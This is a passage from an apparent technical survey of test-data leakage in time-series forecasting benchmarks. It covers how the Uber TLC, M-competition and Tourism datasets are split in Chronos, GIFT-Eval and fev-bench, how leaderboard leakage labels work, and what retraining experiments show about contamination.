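The borough shares also vary by day of the week, with Brooklyn accounting for 21 percent of pickups on Sundays but 14 percent on Tuesdays. The forecast origin of the daily version, 23 June 2015, was a Tuesday. The seasonal naive baseline's scores in the Chronos results suggest that it used a season length of one. If so, it repeated Tuesday's count for the whole week, including the weekend, and was easy to beat.

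### Vehicle Trips and Rideshare

Uber TLC is easy to confuse with two datasets in the Monash archive. Vehicle Trips comes from the same FiveThirtyEight repository, and Rideshare also concerns Uber but has a different origin. GluonTS offers all three, so knowing that a developer used that library isn't enough to tell which dataset a model was trained or tested on.

| | Uber TLC | Vehicle Trips | Rideshare |
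|---|---|---|---|
| One series | Pickups in one location | Daily activity of one for-hire company | One attribute of a ride service at one location |
| Number of series | 262 | 329 | 2,304 |
| Frequency | Daily and hourly | Daily | Hourly |
| Period | January–June 2015 | January–August 2015 | 26 November–18 December 2018 |
| City | New York | New York | Probably Boston |

Meyer and colleagues correctly give Uber TLC and Vehicle Trips as an example of datasets that cite the same source but contain different series. They describe the difference as Uber data in GluonTS and Lyft data in Monash, but the Monash record does not support this. *Vehicle Trips Dataset with Missing Values* (2021) describes 329 daily series on the trips and vehicles of a set of for-hire companies, without mentioning Lyft. FiveThirtyEight's repository has Lyft's individual trips in one file and the daily figures for 329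 companies in another, whose name begins with "other". Vehicle Trips is therefore not a Lyft dataset, though Lyft could be one of the 329 companies.

Borchert, Salinas and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, describe the same dataset as trips by for-hire companies "such as Uber". This is doubtful as well, given the file's name. A researcher could settle both points by searching the file for Lyft's base code and for the eight codes that FiveThirtyEight lists for Uber. (A base is the licensed office that dispatches the cars.)

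Vehicle Trips is also patchy. The source file has 26,181 rows, about a third of the number needed to cover 329 companies every day from January to August. According to OpenML, which hosts another version, some companies are missing whole months. OpenML's version records trips and vehicles separately for each company, which would make 658 series if both were counted, so the Monash total of 329 needs explaining. Borchert and colleagues dropped constant and very short series, which left 314 with an average of 100 days for training.

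The dates matter most for leakage. Vehicle Trips includes the last week of June 2015, which is the test week of the daily Uber series. Even if it contains no Uber trips, its companies worked in the same city, with the same weather and events, and some competed with Uber for passengers. A model trained on Vehicle Trips may therefore have an indirect advantage on Uber TLC, even though a search of its training corpus for "Uber" would find nothing. Some training corpora, such as Time-300B on Hugging Face, contain both versions of Uber TLC as well as Vehicle Trips and Rideshare.

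Rideshare contains a different kind of data. *Rideshare Dataset with Missing Values* (2021), the Monash record, places it in New York and cites a Kaggle dataset as its source. But the Kaggle description, copied in Baselight's *Uber & Lyft Cab Prices*, says that the collectors chose "a few hot locations in Boston" and raises the question of whether baseball games at Fenway, a Boston stadium, affected demand. OpenML links the same description to the Monash file. The New York label is therefore almost certainly a mistake, which Borchert and colleagues and the Chronos developers repeated. Readers can check this against the starting locations named in the Monash file.

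Rideshare does not record trips either. Its collectors queried Uber's and Lyft's systems every five minutes for ride price estimates. The Monash version converts the results into hourly series of prices, distances, surge charges, query counts and five weather measurements. The weather measurements make up a third of the series. Since weather depends on the place and not on the type of car, different services at the same location should have identical weather series.

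Hugging Face's *rideshare (TsFile format)* lists 494,649 of 1,246,464 values, or 40 percent, as missing. In *Rideshare Dataset without Missing Values* (2021), the version that GluonTS uses, the archive's maintainers replaced the missing values with zeros. A model tested on that version scores better if it predicts zeros where the collectors had no data.

Borchert and colleagues count 2,304 series, whereas Chronos's developers count 2,340. The difference probably comes from missing price data rather than a typing error. There are 156 combinations of location, company and service, and 15 attributes for each would make 2,340 series. According to OpenML, 12 of the combinations have no price information. Leaving out their minimum, mean and maximum prices removes 36 series, which gives 2,304.

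The Rideshare dataset was recorded more than three years after Uber TLC and probably in another city, so training on it should give a model little unfair advantage in forecasting the 2015 pickups.

### How the hourly data can reveal the daily test values

Chronos's developers trained on both versions of Uber TLC and held out only the last H values of each series. Their dataset table gives a horizon of 7 for the daily version and 24 for the hourly one. Both versions end on 30 June, so the two splits fall like this:

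| June 2015 | Daily version | Hourly version |
|---|---|---|
| Up to Tuesday 23 | Training | Training |
| Wednesday 24 to Monday 29 | Test | Training |
| Tuesday 30 | Test | Test |

If a daily value is the sum of the 24 hourly values for the same zone, the hourly training data covers six of the seven daily test days. Adding up the hours in each zone for each day from 24 to 29 June would give 1,572 of the 1,834 daily test values without any forecasting. The daily training data doesn't give away the hourly test values in the same way, because it stops a week before the hourly test day.

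This is a deduction from the dataset table, and it still has to be checked that the daily values are sums of the hourly ones and that both versions end on the same day. Daily averages would contain the same information as sums, since they are the sums divided by 24, but the versions might treat hours without pickups differently. AutoGluon's *chronos_datasets*, the released collection, has 262 rows for each version, so a short program could compare them and check both points. The training code would also have to be checked to confirm that the developers cut the hourly series at the end of 29 June and no earlier.

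Whether Chronos benefited is harder to establish. To benefit, it would have had to retain something about late June in particular zones from the hourly data, recognise those zones from their daily totals, and convert the pattern to daily frequency. The developers also trained it on weighted mixtures of up to three series, which makes exact recall less likely. It might more easily have retained something less specific, such as an unusually busy weekend across Manhattan.

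Chronos's published scores give some indication of whether the overlap helped it. The developers trained PatchTST, a neural network, separately on each dataset, so it could not have used the hourly data when forecasting the daily version. If the overlap had helped Chronos a lot, its lead over PatchTST should be larger on the daily version than on the hourly one.

| MASE | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|
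| Chronos, largest | 0.821 | 0.670 |
| Chronos, smallest | 0.906 | 0.689 |
| PatchTST | 0.813 | 0.696 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.378 | 0.931 |

The largest Chronos model is slightly behind PatchTST on the daily version and 4 percent ahead on the hourly one. This counts against a large effect but not a small one, because the two tasks differ in other ways. The largest model's error is 9 percent below the smallest model's on the daily version but only 3 percent below on the hourly version, which points towards an effect because larger models generally memorise more. But the gap between the two models is at least as wide on the hourly M4 series and on New York taxi data as on the daily version, so the larger model may simply forecast better.

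A proper test would train the same model twice, once with the last 24 hours of each hourly series removed and once with the last 168 removed. Any difference in the daily scores beyond the usual variation between training runs would measure the leak. Removing the full week would also be the obvious fix for future models, though developers who treat frequencies as separate datasets have no reason to do it.

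### Half a year of a fast-growing service

Uber was expanding quickly in New York when the commission collected these records. The 2014 files contain 564,516 pickups for April and 1,028,136 for September, an increase of 82 percent in five months. In the first half of 2015 the monthly average was about 2.4 million. A forecaster with only the 2015 data cannot separate growth from seasonality, because a rise in pickups between January and June could come from new customers, warmer weather or both. The 2014 files would help, but they end in September, three months before the 2015 data begin.

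The daily histories have 174 values, or just under 25 weeks. This is long enough to learn a weekly pattern but too short to include a full yearly cycle, so the dataset cannot test whether a model handles yearly patterns.

All 262 series also share the same test window, which is a single Tuesday in the hourly version and one week in the daily version. That week included the city's Pride March on Sunday 28 June, which may have affected many zones at once. By the calculation used for M1, one method would have to beat another on at least 56 percent of the series for the difference to be significant. The required share may be much higher, because the series cover neighbourhoods of one city served by one company.

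A rolling origin would normally solve this, since the hourly series are long enough for many test days, but it helps little with a model like Chronos, which has already trained on the earlier weeks. Newer records would work better. The tutorial that counted 262 zones used 40 million ride-hailing trips from April and May 2024 alone, with the same kind of zone number. An evaluator could build the same type of series from months that a given model cannot have seen, and include several seasons. The 2015 files are still in circulation, and *Chronos-2* (2025), which presents a later model in the Chronos family, also cites FiveThirtyEight's repository.

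## How Chronos and GIFT-Eval divide these datasets between training and testing

Chronos uses the Uber pickups for both training and testing, but M5 and Tourism only for testing. GIFT-Eval, a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, includes all three in its training data and tests on M4. A model can therefore have no leakage on one benchmark but severe leakage on the other.

### The three groups in Chronos

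Ansari and colleagues sorted 55 datasets into three groups. They wanted to keep as many commonly used datasets as possible for zero-shot tests while leaving enough variety for training.

| Use | Datasets | Series | M-competition, Tourism and Uber sets in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 13 | 795,936 | None |
| Training and in-domain test | 15 | 97,272 | M4 monthly, weekly, daily and hourly; Uber TLC daily and hourly |
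| Zero-shot test | 27 | 190,674 | M1, M3 and Tourism (yearly, quarterly and monthly); M4 yearly and quarterly; M5 |

The M-competition and Tourism sets make up 12 of the 27 zero-shot tasks, and therefore 44 percent of the weight in the combined score.

Small datasets played a larger part in training than their size suggests. The developers made 10 million training series, each by using one real series alone or mixing two or three. According to the published algorithm, every pick of a real series begins with a random choice among the 28 training datasets, regardless of size. Hourly Uber TLC would then have supplied about 714,000 picks, or 2,700 for each of its 262 series, compared with about 15 for each monthly M4 series. About 450 of the 2,700 would have been used unmixed. The model thus had many chances to memorise the hourly pickups. It had fewer for the last days of June, because each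 pick takes a randomly placed stretch of a series and fewer stretches reach the end.

On the in-domain tasks, the two largest Chronos models had the best combined scores. On the zero-shot tasks, the largest came second on MASE. The developers then fine-tuned the 46-million-parameter version on the history of each zero-shot dataset, and it moved into first place, ahead of the zero-shot version with 710 million. Training on a dataset's history therefore improved results more than a fifteenfold increase in size did. This makes it uneven to compare a model trained on that history with one that wasn't, even if neither was trained on the test window.

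Ansari and colleagues concede in a footnote that a rigorous zero-shot test would use only datasets that start after the training data end. They considered the risk of using earlier datasets minimal because the training and test datasets overlap only in their broad categories. None of the 12 tasks would meet the stricter standard, because the training data include bike trips in Mexico City up to 2022. The M4 organisers, for example, drew their series in December 2017.

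Chronos's reason for accepting this risk is also weaker for some datasets. The yearly and quarterly M4 series used for zero-shot testing come from the same database as the monthly series used in training. Both the training data and one of the zero-shot datasets include daily temperatures from Australian weather stations.

### GIFT-Eval and the weight of M4

Aksu and colleagues built the test part of GIFT-Eval from 23 datasets, or 28 if M4's six frequencies count separately. Many datasets appear at several frequencies, and some have short, medium and long horizons, for a total of 97 configurations. M4 keeps its original horizons, so each of its frequencies is one configuration.

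| | M4 | All of GIFT-Eval | M4's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 99,974 | 144,246 | 69% |
| Observations | 25.3 million | 158.0 million | 16% |
| Configurations | 6 | 97 | 6% |

The leaderboard weights every configuration equally, so M4's six configurations account for only 6 percent of the ranking. A set of 22 series of computer-system measurements, taken every ten seconds, also has six configurations and so has the same influence. The total of 144,000 series is therefore a poor guide to the test's variety.

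Aksu and colleagues describe the test part as the last 10 percent of each series. That can't be exact for yearly M4, where the average series has 37 values and a tenth of it is shorter than the six-value forecast horizon.

### What the training corpus contains

GIFT-Eval also offers a training corpus of 88 datasets and about 230 billion observations, so that developers can train a model without using the test data. Aksu and colleagues derived it from LOTSA, a collection that Gerald Woo and colleagues introduced in 2024 with their model Moirai. Aksu's team removed some datasets from LOTSA to use for testing, and later retrained Moirai on the rest.

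GIFT-Eval lists M1, M3, M5, Tourism and both Uber TLC sets in its pretraining corpus, but not M4. It also gives the number of observations in each dataset, which can be compared with the full lengths of the series to see whether the corpus contains the test windows.

| Dataset | Series in the corpus | Average length there | Average full length | Horizon | Test windows in the corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
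| M1 yearly | 106 of 181 | 29.6 | 24 | 6 | Yes |
| M1 quarterly | 198 of 203 | 49.8 | 48 | 8 | Yes |
| M1 monthly | 617 | 72.8 | 90 | 18 | No |
| M3 yearly | 645 | 28.4 | 28 | 6 | Yes |
| M3 quarterly | 756 | 48.9 | 48 | 8 | Yes |
| M3 monthly | 1,428 | 99.3 | 117 | 18 | No |
| M5 | 30,490 | 1,913 | 1,969 (longest series) | 28 | No |
| Tourism yearly | 419 of 518 | 26.7 | 24 | 4 | Yes |
| Tourism quarterly | 427 | 91.6 | 99 | 8 | No |
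| Tourism monthly | 366 | 274.6 | 298 | 24 | No |
| Uber TLC daily | 262 | 179.7 | 181 | 7 | Mostly |
| Uber TLC hourly | 262 | 4,311 | 4,344 | 24 | Probably |

The full lengths come from the Chronos paper, which gives them without decimals. For M5, the table gives the length of the longest series instead of the average. The M5 series in the Chronos version average 1,562 days, probably because that version leaves out the days before a product's first sale. The M3 monthly series in the corpus are shorter than the full series by 18 values, which is exactly the forecast horizon, while the M3 yearly series are complete. The M5 series in the corpus stop after 1,913 days, before the 28 practice days and the test window that follows them.

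The corpus lacks some of the yearly M1 and yearly Tourism series, but it must include the test windows of the rest. If the compilers had removed those windows too, the missing series would have to be shorter than any in the original datasets. The daily Uber series are only 1.3 days shorter on average than the full record, so the corpus must contain at least four fifths of their test values. The hourly series are missing about the same amount of time, which suggests that they also run to the end of the record.

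None of this affects scores on GIFT-Eval, which does not test on these datasets. It matters when a model trained on the corpus is evaluated on Chronos's zero-shot benchmark. Five of the 12 M-competition and Tourism tasks then involve direct leakage (yearly and quarterly M1 and M3, and yearly Tourism), another five are in-domain tests, and only the two M4 tasks remain zero-shot.

Of the 27 tasks in the Chronos benchmark, 17 use datasets from GIFT-Eval's training corpus. Another seven share a source with GIFT-Eval's test data, according to *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026). The other three have no connection to GIFT-Eval.

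Indirect leakage is possible even though M4 is left out of the corpus. The corpus includes FRED-MD, a set of 107 monthly American economic indicators, and M4 has 10,016 monthly macroeconomic series from public sources. Some of the M4 series may be the same indicators, but this is hard to check because the M4 organisers removed the series names.

### The same datasets in different roles

The next table shows each dataset's role for several models. "TimesFM" refers to the first version of Google's model, and Chronos-2 appeared in 2025. The last column covers the model in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026), whose developers trained it only on simulated series and evaluated it on real data. "Test" means a zero-shot test, and a dash means that the developers did not use the dataset or that its role is unconfirmed.

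| | Chronos | GIFT-Eval | Moirai | TimesFM | Chronos-2 | Simulation Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Test | Training | Training | – | Test | Test |
| M3 | Test | Training | Training | – | Test | Test |
| M4 yearly, quarterly | Test | Test | Probably training | Training | Test | Test |
| M4 monthly, weekly, daily, hourly | Training and in-domain test | Test | Probably training | Training | Test, perhaps after training on the histories | Test |
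| M5 | Test | Training | Training | – | Test | – |
| Tourism | Test | Training | Training | – | Test | Test |
| Uber TLC | Training and in-domain test | Training | Training | – | Probably training | – |

Several published comparisons are therefore not zero-shot for every model they include. When Ansari and colleagues tested Moirai on their zero-shot benchmark, the model had already been trained on at least 10 of the 12 M-competition and Tourism datasets, which they acknowledged may have helped it. Chronos still outperformed Moirai, so the overlap does not weaken their claim that Chronos is better. But Moirai also outperformed the remaining pretrained models, and the overlap makes that result less certain.

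The first Chronos models have an advantage on GIFT-Eval because they trained on the histories of four of the six M4 datasets. TimesFM, which also trained on M4, has an advantage too. Of the models in the table, only the one trained on simulated data has a clearly zero-shot score on all of M4.

### Labels on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard

GIFT-Eval's public leaderboard originally did not show which models had trained on test data. After several groups asked for fairer comparisons, Aksu and colleagues added a column for test-data leakage on 5 August 2025 and a "zero-shot" model type on 25 August. Submitters assign both labels themselves in a short file that accompanies their results.

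| What the model trained on | Leakage label | Eligible for "zero-shot"? |
|---|---|---|
| Some of GIFT-Eval's test data | Yes | No |
| Only the official training part of GIFT-Eval datasets | No | No |
| No GIFT-Eval dataset | No | Yes |

Chronos-2 belongs in the middle row. *Chronos-2* reports that the model was trained on earlier parts of some GIFT-Eval datasets, but that the benchmark's test data was excluded at every sampling frequency. This is stricter than how the first Chronos handled Uber TLC. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists Chronos-2 as the best pretrained model on the leaderboard on 9 April 2026. It notes that both Chronos-2 and TTM-R3-PT, in fifth place, had trained on some GIFT-Eval training data, so their zero-shot scores were not entirely rigorous. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports that its model, iAmTime,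 was not trained on the benchmark's data, so iAmTime would fit the last row.

Outsiders often cannot check a "No" in the leakage column. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) notes that many developers do not release their training data, and that a later version of a model may be trained on a benchmark that was not in an earlier version's training data. Checking a system that combines several models means relying on even more developers' declarations. For example, *TW3Cast* (2026) describes a system that chooses among lightly fine-tuned foundation models, and its claim to be free of overlap is based partly on what each model's developers declared.

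A developer can also correctly answer "No" under the rules after training on near copies of test values. The rules treat the official training data as safe because it comes from earlier in each series than the test window, but the Tartu team found that some official M4 histories contain near copies of other series' test values.

A "Yes" does not show how much of the test data a model has seen, or whether seeing it helped. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) reports that leakage is declared for both the first TimesFM and Lag-Llama, another early foundation model. Both did worse than the seasonal naive forecast, which only repeats old values, with combined MASE scores 1.077 and 1.228 times as high.

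### The leading models in late 2026

On 7 September 2026 the GIFT-Eval leaderboard had 128 entries. Sikder and Pillutla report that the top ten were all agentic pipelines, which select or combine several forecasting models for each series. STRIDE w/ Synapse was first, followed by EXAONE-Forecast-Agent and LS-MoE. No leakage was declared for any of the ten, but it was for 17 lower entries. Nine of the ten also had no code for reproducing their results. Each entry is labelled with only one model type, so the "agentic" label does not show whether the models inside a pipeline had been trained on GIFT-Eval's training data.

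The leaderboard ranks all entries on each configuration and sorts them by average rank. Sikder and Pillutla calculated that the average ranks of two neighbouring entries in the top ten would typically have to differ by 6.8 places for the difference to be reliably detectable with 28 datasets, but the typical gap was 0.91. By 13 November the board had grown to 170 entries, the required difference had risen to 17.3 places, and the typical gap had fallen to 0.48. The economics and finance page, which contains only M4, was the worst of the ten subdivisions they examined, with a smallest detectable difference 43 times the typical gap.

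Average ranks also change when other teams enter. Before three new entries arrived on 7 September, limix_moe was just ahead of CastStar, which was just ahead of Falcon-Agent. Afterwards, the order of these three models was reversed, although nobody had rerun them.

The geometric mean of error ratios does not have this problem, because it uses only a model's own errors and the baseline's. By that measure, 16 or 17 entries were statistically tied for first, depending on the test. They included TimesFM-3, a pretrained model that anyone can download, so the evidence does not show that a user needs an agentic pipeline.

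The leaderboard also doesn't show how much history each model received. When Sikder and Pillutla limited the input to 512 time steps, the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Datadog's Toto both rose by 15.3 percent, more than the 11.8 percent gap between the best and worst of the top ten models on the same 70 configurations.

### How fev-bench handles overlap

*fev-bench* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks that also relies on developers to declare overlap. The paper considers detecting leakage automatically, but identifying a model's training data from the model itself is still an open research problem.

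When developers declare leakage, GIFT-Eval labels their model and keeps its scores, whereas fev-bench replaces the model's score on each affected task with a substitute. The fev-bench organisers argue that this discourages developers from training on the benchmark without penalising them too heavily for admitting overlap.

Suppose a model's errors are 40 percent below the baseline's on every task, and the substitute's are 35 percent below. If the organisers replace 28 of the model's 100 scores, its combined relative score worsens from 0.600 to 0.614, which is a modest penalty. But a model weaker than the substitute gains from the replacement, so its developers have no reason under this rule to avoid training on the benchmark's data.

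The 28 tasks in this example match the 28 percent overlap that *Chronos-2* reports for Moirai-2.0 on fev-bench. The paper reports 8 percent each for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, and zero for the Chronos-2 model. *TS-ICL* (2026) gives 10 percent for TimesFM-2.5 and leaves both that model and Moirai-2.0 out of its main comparison.

Salesforce runs GIFT-Eval and also develops Moirai, one of the models evaluated on it. Several of the people who created fev-bench work on Chronos at Amazon. This overlap makes independent checks more valuable, though it does not show bias.

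Chronos's own zero-shot benchmark now has similar flags. Sikder and Pillutla counted 74 results, about 13 percent of the leaderboard's total, from models that had trained on the dataset being tested. Even after they replaced these with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, a later version of Chronos, only one of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten differed significantly.

### Choosing datasets to suit a model

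Even without leakage, developers can make a model look better by choosing which datasets to report. Luis Roque, Vitor Cerqueira and colleagues measured this effect in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2025). By choosing four datasets to suit each method, they could make almost half of the methods look best and put 77 percent in the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of picking the wrong method as best by about 40 percent.

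Model rankings on Chronos's zero-shot benchmark depend on which datasets are included. Across all 27, the largest Chronos model came second, well ahead of the much older Theta method. But Theta had a lower MASE than that model on all four of the yearly datasets from M1, M3, M4 and Tourism.

Model developers cannot make this choice when the benchmark is fixed, but its organisers still have to choose the datasets and their weights. Sikder and Pillutla examined ten subdivisions of GIFT-Eval, and on three of them the leader differed from the overall leader. One entry placed 43rd by average rank but seventh by the geometric mean. If GIFT-Eval gave every series equal weight, M4 would account for 69 percent of the result.

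## Experiments that train models without the benchmark data

Researchers can find out how much exposure to a benchmark's data improves a model's score by training a model without that data. Three experiments have trained models this way, one on a public corpus with the benchmark data removed, one on private retail data and one on simulated series.

### Moirai with and without GIFT-Eval's datasets

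Aksu and colleagues tested two versions of Moirai on GIFT-Eval, each in three sizes. The released version was trained on LOTSA. They trained the other on GIFT-Eval's corpus, which is LOTSA without the datasets the benchmark uses for testing. They list five datasets that LOTSA shares with the benchmark: Seattle road traffic, two other transport datasets (M_DENSE and SZ-Taxi), restaurant visits and product sales.

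None of the five comes from the M-competitions, Tourism or Uber, so the experiment does not measure how much exposure to those datasets helps. The retrained Moirai is also not free of exposure to them, because GIFT-Eval's corpus contains most of them.

The next table shows each model's WQL divided by the seasonal naive forecast's WQL. Each cell lists the released model first and the retrained model second.

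| Dataset and model size | 48 steps ahead | 480 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic (5-minute), small | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
| Seattle traffic, base | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.38 / 0.57 |
| Seattle traffic, large | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.31 / 0.65 | 0.36 / 0.59 |
| M_DENSE (hourly), small | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.33 |
| M_DENSE, base | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
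| M_DENSE, large | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.23 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.45 |

At 48 steps, the large released model's error is less than 25 percent lower than the large retrained model's, but at 480 steps it is only about half the retrained model's. The small released and retrained models barely differ. On the 15-minute SZ-Taxi data, the released and retrained models score almost the same at every size and horizon, with one exception. Averaged over all five datasets and their frequencies at the shortest horizon (30 steps for daily series and 48 for the rest), the released model's error is 6 percent lower for the large size, 3 percent lower for the base size and 3 percent higher for the small size. These modest differences are more relevant here because the M-competition and Tourism horizons are all 48 steps or fewer.

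The original results also cover hourly Seattle traffic, but the entries for 480 and 720 steps are identical to those for M_DENSE at 48 and 480 steps. The M_DENSE figures match the benchmark's main results, so the Seattle entries are probably copying errors. Meyer and colleagues reprinted some of these results, including the duplicates, and calculated from them that leakage lowers the percentage error by an average of 8, 15 and 29 points at the three horizons.

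The entries are errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so these numbers are not percentage points. Removing the duplicates changes the two longer-horizon averages only slightly, to 17 and 30, but almost half of each average comes from the large model on M_DENSE. Including the datasets tested only at the short horizon lowers that horizon's average from 8 to 3.

Aksu and colleagues write of "data leakage from training sets" but do not state whether LOTSA contained the test windows. Meyer and colleagues assume that the released model had seen test data. Aksu and colleagues' list of affected datasets gives that assumption some support. It omits M4 and nine other GIFT-Eval datasets that *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* lists as training data for the released Moirai. Aksu and colleagues may have counted only datasets that LOTSA holds in full. Comparing the lengths of the series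 in LOTSA and GIFT-Eval would show whether LOTSA contained the test windows.

The simulation study also lists M_DENSE and the restaurant data as unseen by Moirai, whereas Aksu and colleagues list them as seen. If the simulation study were right, leakage could not explain the M_DENSE results. Aksu and colleagues are more likely to be correct, because one of them, Gerald Woo, led the work on LOTSA.

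Removing a dataset removes its legitimate history as well as any test windows, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of training on the same domain from the benefit of leakage. The two versions also come from separate training runs, and runs can vary considerably. On M_DENSE at 480 steps, the large retrained model does worse than the small one (0.45 against 0.33), so part of the gap between the large model's two versions may reflect a poor run. A better control would be to retrain Moirai several times on each corpus, or to add copies of test series to an otherwise identical corpus.

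The retrained models also provide a test on M4 because their corpus leaves it out. The large model has a relative WQL of 0.736, close to TimesFM's 0.729 and better than the 0.774 of the largest Chronos model tested, although TimesFM and Chronos both trained on M4 data. A model can therefore score well on M4 without training on it, though economic series in the corpus may overlap with M4's. The small and base models score 0.853 and 1.04, which also suggests that the runs vary considerably.

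### Networks trained on private retail data

Olivares and colleagues at Amazon kept all public data out of training. They rebuilt four neural networks (N-BEATS, PatchTST, MQCNN and Chronos-Bolt) with a common training and evaluation procedure. The training data combined 1.58 billion private retail demand series with artificial series made from trends, waves and random noise. They tested the networks on 15 sets of series from M1, M3, M4 and Tourism, at the original forecast horizons.

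Indirect leakage is also unlikely for the older datasets. The longest retail series cover about six years, and some come from cashierless shops, which did not exist when the M1 and M3 data were recorded. However, outsiders cannot check the private data.

The two statistical baselines were an automatic ARIMA procedure and an average of ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta and complex exponential smoothing. The second is the same kind of ensemble as SCUM in the Chronos results. The next table gives WQL, reported in the paper as scaled CRPS, for the monthly and yearly sets. The two "released" models are the public versions, trained by their developers.

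| WQL | ARIMA | Ensemble | N-BEATS | PatchTST | Chronos-Bolt, retrained | Chronos-Bolt, released | TimesFM, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.154 | 0.168 | 0.152 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.173 | 0.130 |
| M1 yearly | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.151 | 0.137 | 0.163 | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| M3 monthly | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.089 |
| M3 yearly | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.127 | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0.114 | 0.144 |
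| M4 monthly | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.108 | 0.066 |
| M4 yearly | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.144 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| Tourism monthly | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.211 | 0.201 | 0.194 | 0.155 | 0.085 |
| Tourism yearly | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.156 | 0.103 | 0.167 |

Olivares and colleagues conclude that the statistical methods consistently beat foundation models, by 8.2 percent on WQL and 20 percent on MASE when larger datasets count for more. They leave TimesFM out of this comparison because it had trained on M4. They report that the statistical methods had the lowest errors on 11 of the 15 datasets.

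Their detailed results are less one-sided. On at least six sets, one of the four retrained networks has a lower WQL than both baselines. The MASE results contradict the claim in the text that no network ever comes first. PatchTST beats both baselines on nine sets, and its average MASE is about 5 percent lower than the ensemble's if every series has equal weight. The 20 percent gap therefore needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

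The retrained networks fail most clearly on monthly and quarterly Tourism, where the best of them scores 0.122 and 0.116, compared with 0.082 and 0.075 for the ensemble. These two datasets also have the most irregular series. Olivares and colleagues classify series with a scheme developed for product demand, in which a series is erratic if its values vary widely relative to their average.

| Erratic series (%) | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
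|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| M3 | 10 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| M4 | 18 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 17 |
| Tourism | 23 | 39 | 51 | – | – | – |

None of M3's 174 "other" series are erratic, compared with about 10 percent of all M4 series. An erratic series can still be predictable, because steady growth or a strong summer peak also makes values vary widely. Many of the monthly Tourism series may be highly seasonal, which would suit the statistical methods.

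### Is the cause missing leakage or weaker training data?

The retail experiment removed the benchmark data, but it also replaced a varied public corpus with records from one industry. Several details suggest that the retail records were poor preparation for these tests. Olivares and colleagues write that their data run from daily to yearly frequency, but the real datasets they list are only daily, weekly and monthly. The monthly series have at most 58 observations, fewer than five yearly cycles, whereas a typical monthly Tourism history has about 300.

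Adding artificial series lowered N-BEATS's average WQL from 0.116 to 0.108. Those series contain no information about the benchmark, so the improvement can't have come from leaked values, and the retail data must have lacked something else.

The networks also trained on much less data than the total of 1.58 billion series suggests. N-BEATS trained for 60,000 steps with 256 examples each, or about 15 million examples, so it used at most about 1 percent of the series. It also received only the latest 48 observations of each history.

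The result therefore does not show that leakage was responsible for the good scores of earlier foundation models. The retrained version of Chronos-Bolt, which had never seen M4, even has a lower (better) WQL than the released version on monthly M4 (0.097 against 0.108), weekly M4 (0.050 against 0.053) and daily M4 (0.019 against 0.028). The first Chronos trained on M4 histories at all three of these frequencies. It did not train on yearly M4, where the released version of Chronos-Bolt does much better than the retrained one.

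Olivares and colleagues state that neither TimesFM nor Chronos-Bolt is a zero-shot model, because both had trained on M4. This claim is too broad, since neither the first TimesFM nor Chronos had trained on M1, M3 or Tourism, according to the list in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*.

The warning looks justified for TimesFM's M4 scores. Its WQL is 31 percent below the better baseline's on monthly M4 and 21 percent below on yearly M4, but only 6 percent below on monthly M3 and level on yearly M3. The simulation study describes TimesFM as trained on "the full M4 dataset", whereas the test windows were held out of the first Chronos's training data. If "full" includes those windows, this might explain why TimesFM has a large advantage on M4 and Chronos-Bolt does not.

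The released models' scores in the retail study also need checking. The study reports a WQL of 0.148 for Chronos-Bolt on quarterly Tourism, about twice the 0.074 that Chronos's developers reported for even their smallest first-generation model. The statistical ensemble scores 0.075 in both papers, so the difference may come from how Olivares and colleagues ran Chronos-Bolt.

### Training only on simulated series

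*Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* goes further and uses no real series in training. Its developers built a simulator, SarSim0, that produces new series while a network trains:

1. It draws a random seasonal ARIMA model and generates a series from it. Random settings often produce series that explode. If each value is 1.1 times the previous one plus noise, a shock grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps, whereas with a factor of 0.9 it almost disappears. SarSim0 therefore draws only from settings whose shocks die out, and then adds trends in a separate step.
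2. For some series, it combines a fast cycle $b_t$ with a slower one $e_t$, either by adding them or by letting the slow one change the size of the fast one: $y_t = (1 + \omega e_t)\, b_t$. With ω = 0.5, a daily peak of 100 becomes 150 when the slow cycle is at its maximum of 1, and 50 when it is at its minimum of −1.
3. It adds one of three kinds of noise to some series, to imitate sporadic sales, sudden bursts and changing volatility.

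The developers trained N-BEATS on about a billion such series, and trained PatchTST and a small Chronos model in the same way. The next table compares them with models trained on real data. The third column gives average WQL weighted by the number of series, so M4 has 95 percent of the weight. The last column gives WQL relative to the seasonal naive forecast, with each GIFT-Eval configuration weighted equally.

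| Model | Training data | M1, M3, M4 and Tourism | GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Each series' own history | 0.096 | 0.912 |
| N-BEATS | Training part of each dataset | 0.095 | 0.815 |
| PatchTST | Training part of each dataset | 0.090 | 0.587 |
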